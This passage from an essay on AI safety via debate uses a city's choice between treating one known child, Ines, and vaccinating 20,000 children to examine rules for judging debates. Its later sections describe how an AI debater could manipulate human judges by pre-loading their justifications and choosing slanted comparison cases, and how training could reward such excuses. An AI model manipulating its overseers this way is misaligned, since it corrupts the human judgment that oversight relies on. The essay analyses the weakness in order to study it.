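4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply this to safely raising human intelligence. Most people who think raising it would do harm would also object to lowering it, yet it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly right. Defenders of the status quo can sometimes answer this challenge. For example, the United States might reasonably keep its traditional units, even if the metric system is better, because switching would cost so much.

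In the debate about Ines, the quantity could be the share of the city's health budget that goes to expensive treatments for individuals. Suppose the judge refuses to reduce that share to pay for vaccinations. The opponent then asks whether the city should cancel 20,000 existing vaccinations to treat another child like Ines. If the judge refuses that too, Ines's name and story can't be the whole explanation, because the other child could have them too. The judge might say that a city shouldn't withdraw care people are relying on. That is a respectable reason, and it suggests that the city could finish Ines's course and then spend the money on vaccinations, an option neither debater offered.

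Bostrom and Ord designed the test to assess overall consequences, and for quantities that vary by degrees, which limits its use here. The budget can vary by degrees, but Ines either gets her last year of treatment or doesn't. A judge who thinks the city owes her that year whatever the consequences doesn't need to show that the present budget is the best one.

They also propose a Double Reversal Test, which accounts for the drawbacks of switching. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment would raise it by the same amount. People should surely take the treatment. Years later the poison starts to clear, and intelligence will rise unless someone adds more. If adding more would be absurd, there is a strong case that raising intelligence would have been good in the first place.

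The city's version might begin with a cut in the national grant for vaccines. The city moves its treatment money into vaccination to keep the number of vaccinated children steady, and years later the grant returns. If the city should then leave its money in vaccination and let the number rise, there seems to be a case for moving the money today. But by the time the grant returns, no child is two-thirds of the way through a treatment, as Ines is, so the scenario removes her situation along with the judge's attachment to the status quo.

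### Counting only verdicts that survive rewording

Under the last rule, the organisers show several versions of the debate, each to a separate panel. The versions differ in whether they name Ines, whether her story or the numbers come first, and whether the question is worded as "stop paying for Ines" or "pay for 20,000 vaccinations". The organisers accept a verdict only if the same side wins on every panel.

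The American participants in the vaccine experiment each read one of eight versions, which covered four combinations of names and photographs in two orders. The five children won a majority in six versions. The one child won 54% in the version that identified only him and mentioned him first, and exactly half in another. Under this rule, the Americans would have reached no verdict. In the two Swedish experiments, which had eight versions in total, the five children won every time.

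The rule stops a debater from winning because of a particular phrase or the speaking order, but it can also throw out a well-informed verdict. If judges need the full story to understand what losing the treatment would mean for Ines, the panels that read a plain version may vote the other way, and the organisers will discard the verdict of the panels that understood.

When the panels disagree, the city still has to decide what to do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system facing unresolved disagreement can usually fall back on inaction or more human deliberation, which they hope is safe, if not ideal. In this debate, inaction means the city keeps paying for Ines and the 20,000 children go without the vaccine, so the rule favours the side that wants no change.

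It is also expensive, because it needs many judges. Suppose 60% of all possible judges favour vaccination however the question is worded, so there is no framing effect to detect. Four panels of 25 would all produce a majority for vaccination only about 51% of the time. Four panels of 100 would do so about 90% of the time, but that takes 400 people to settle one question. AI judges would be much cheaper, but a bias shared by all copies of a model would persist under every wording.

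### Does it matter that Ines is a known child?

All four rules face the objection that someone has to decide what is relevant before excluding an appeal as irrelevant. The AI system that rewrites the speeches has to treat Ines's name as either information or decoration, and the organisers of the panels have to decide whether removing it changes the debate or only the wording. But the two sides disagree partly about whether it matters that Ines is a known child, while nobody can yet say which four children would die of meningitis. Anyone who rules her identity irrelevant has largely decided for vaccination before the judge reads anything.

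The philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), notes that people tend to think they have stronger obligations to rescue an identified victim than a statistical one. Some philosophers share this view, while others think only the expected number of lives should count.

The case is difficult partly because being "known" combines several facts about Ines. She has a name and a face, the city has already begun to treat her, and she will almost certainly die without the treatment, whereas the vaccine would spare each of the 20,000 children a risk of about 1 in 5,000. Few people would say that a name gives a child a stronger claim, since all the other children have names too. The size of her risk is a better reason to favour her. If we compare people one at a time, Ines stands to lose far more than any other child. Those who favour vaccination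 reply that we should add the small risks together, which come to four deaths.

So the organisers could perhaps remove Ines's name without taking sides, but they couldn't remove the near-certainty of her death. Even the name is hard to separate from the rest, because it may help a judge think of her as one person with everything to lose.

### Asking the judge afterwards

The best reply to the objection is that the organisers can ask the judge which features matter instead of deciding themselves. After the verdict, they would explain what seems to have influenced it and ask whether the judge stands by it. They might report that 49% of panellists sided with Ines when they knew her name and 36% when they didn't, the same gap as in the American experiment. One judge might change sides, finding it absurd to have voted for a name. Another might keep the verdict, deciding that the name only made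 it easier to see how much Ines would lose.

This fits Irving and Askell's definition of the right answer as the one people would give after someone pointed out their biases. They also suggest that asking people which of two options they prefer in light of a particular argument may be better than just asking which they prefer.

However, figures for a group can't show whether the name changed this particular judge's mind, and the judge may assume that it only affected other people. Endorsement also doesn't protect against a prejudice the judge is happy to have. If someone had told a judge from Huck's town that Jim's race had influenced the verdict, the judge would probably have said that it should.

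### A debater who prepares the judge's answer

A skilled debater who knows the organisers will ask this question can prepare the judge to answer it. The debater for Ines might say, "They will tell you that you voted for her because you know her name. Of course you did. That is how people come to be responsible for one another." The judge can then sincerely give that reason when asked. The debater for vaccination can do the same by warning the judge that any lingering reluctance is a bias.

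Choosing what the judge compares Ines with may be more effective. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren et al., 2017) studied how people deal with conflicting reactions to two trolley cases. In one, a switch diverts the trolley towards one person, and in the other, the switch drops someone into the trolley's path. People who see the cases separately mostly approve only of diverting the trolley, which fits the doctrine of double effect.

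When people considered the two cases together, they tended to reject that doctrine. Some moved towards saving the most lives in both cases, and others towards refusing to act in either. Barak-Corren and Bazerman had expected seeing both cases to make people look for a principle they could state and would endorse on reflection. Their participants became more consistent, but in opposite directions, so if there is a right answer, some of them moved away from it.

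A debater can exploit this by comparing Ines's case to one that favors their side. One debater could describe a miner trapped underground whom rescuers can still reach, which suggests that we don't abandon someone we can save. The other could describe a doctor with enough of a drug to cure either one patient or four, which suggests that we should save as many as we can. A judge might sincerely endorse either principle, depending on which debater found the more striking comparison.

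The organisers could make this harder by choosing the comparisons themselves before the debate and asking the judge about both. They could also wait a week before asking, so that the judge would remember less of the debaters' wording. But choosing fair comparisons requires a view about which similarities between cases are important, which brings back some of the original objection.

Even so, the question somewhat limits what a skilled debater can do. The paper chain probably works best on a judge who doesn't notice its effect. If the organisers are going to tell the judge that it won votes, the debater has to either leave it out or argue openly that it is relevant, and the opponent can answer that argument.

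How much this helps would depend on what the developers reward. If a debater wins only when the judge later endorses the verdict, training will strengthen whatever produces endorsement, including ready-made excuses. If the developers reward the original verdict and use the later answers only as a check, the debater has no direct incentive to influence those answers. It still gains from the paper chain, though.
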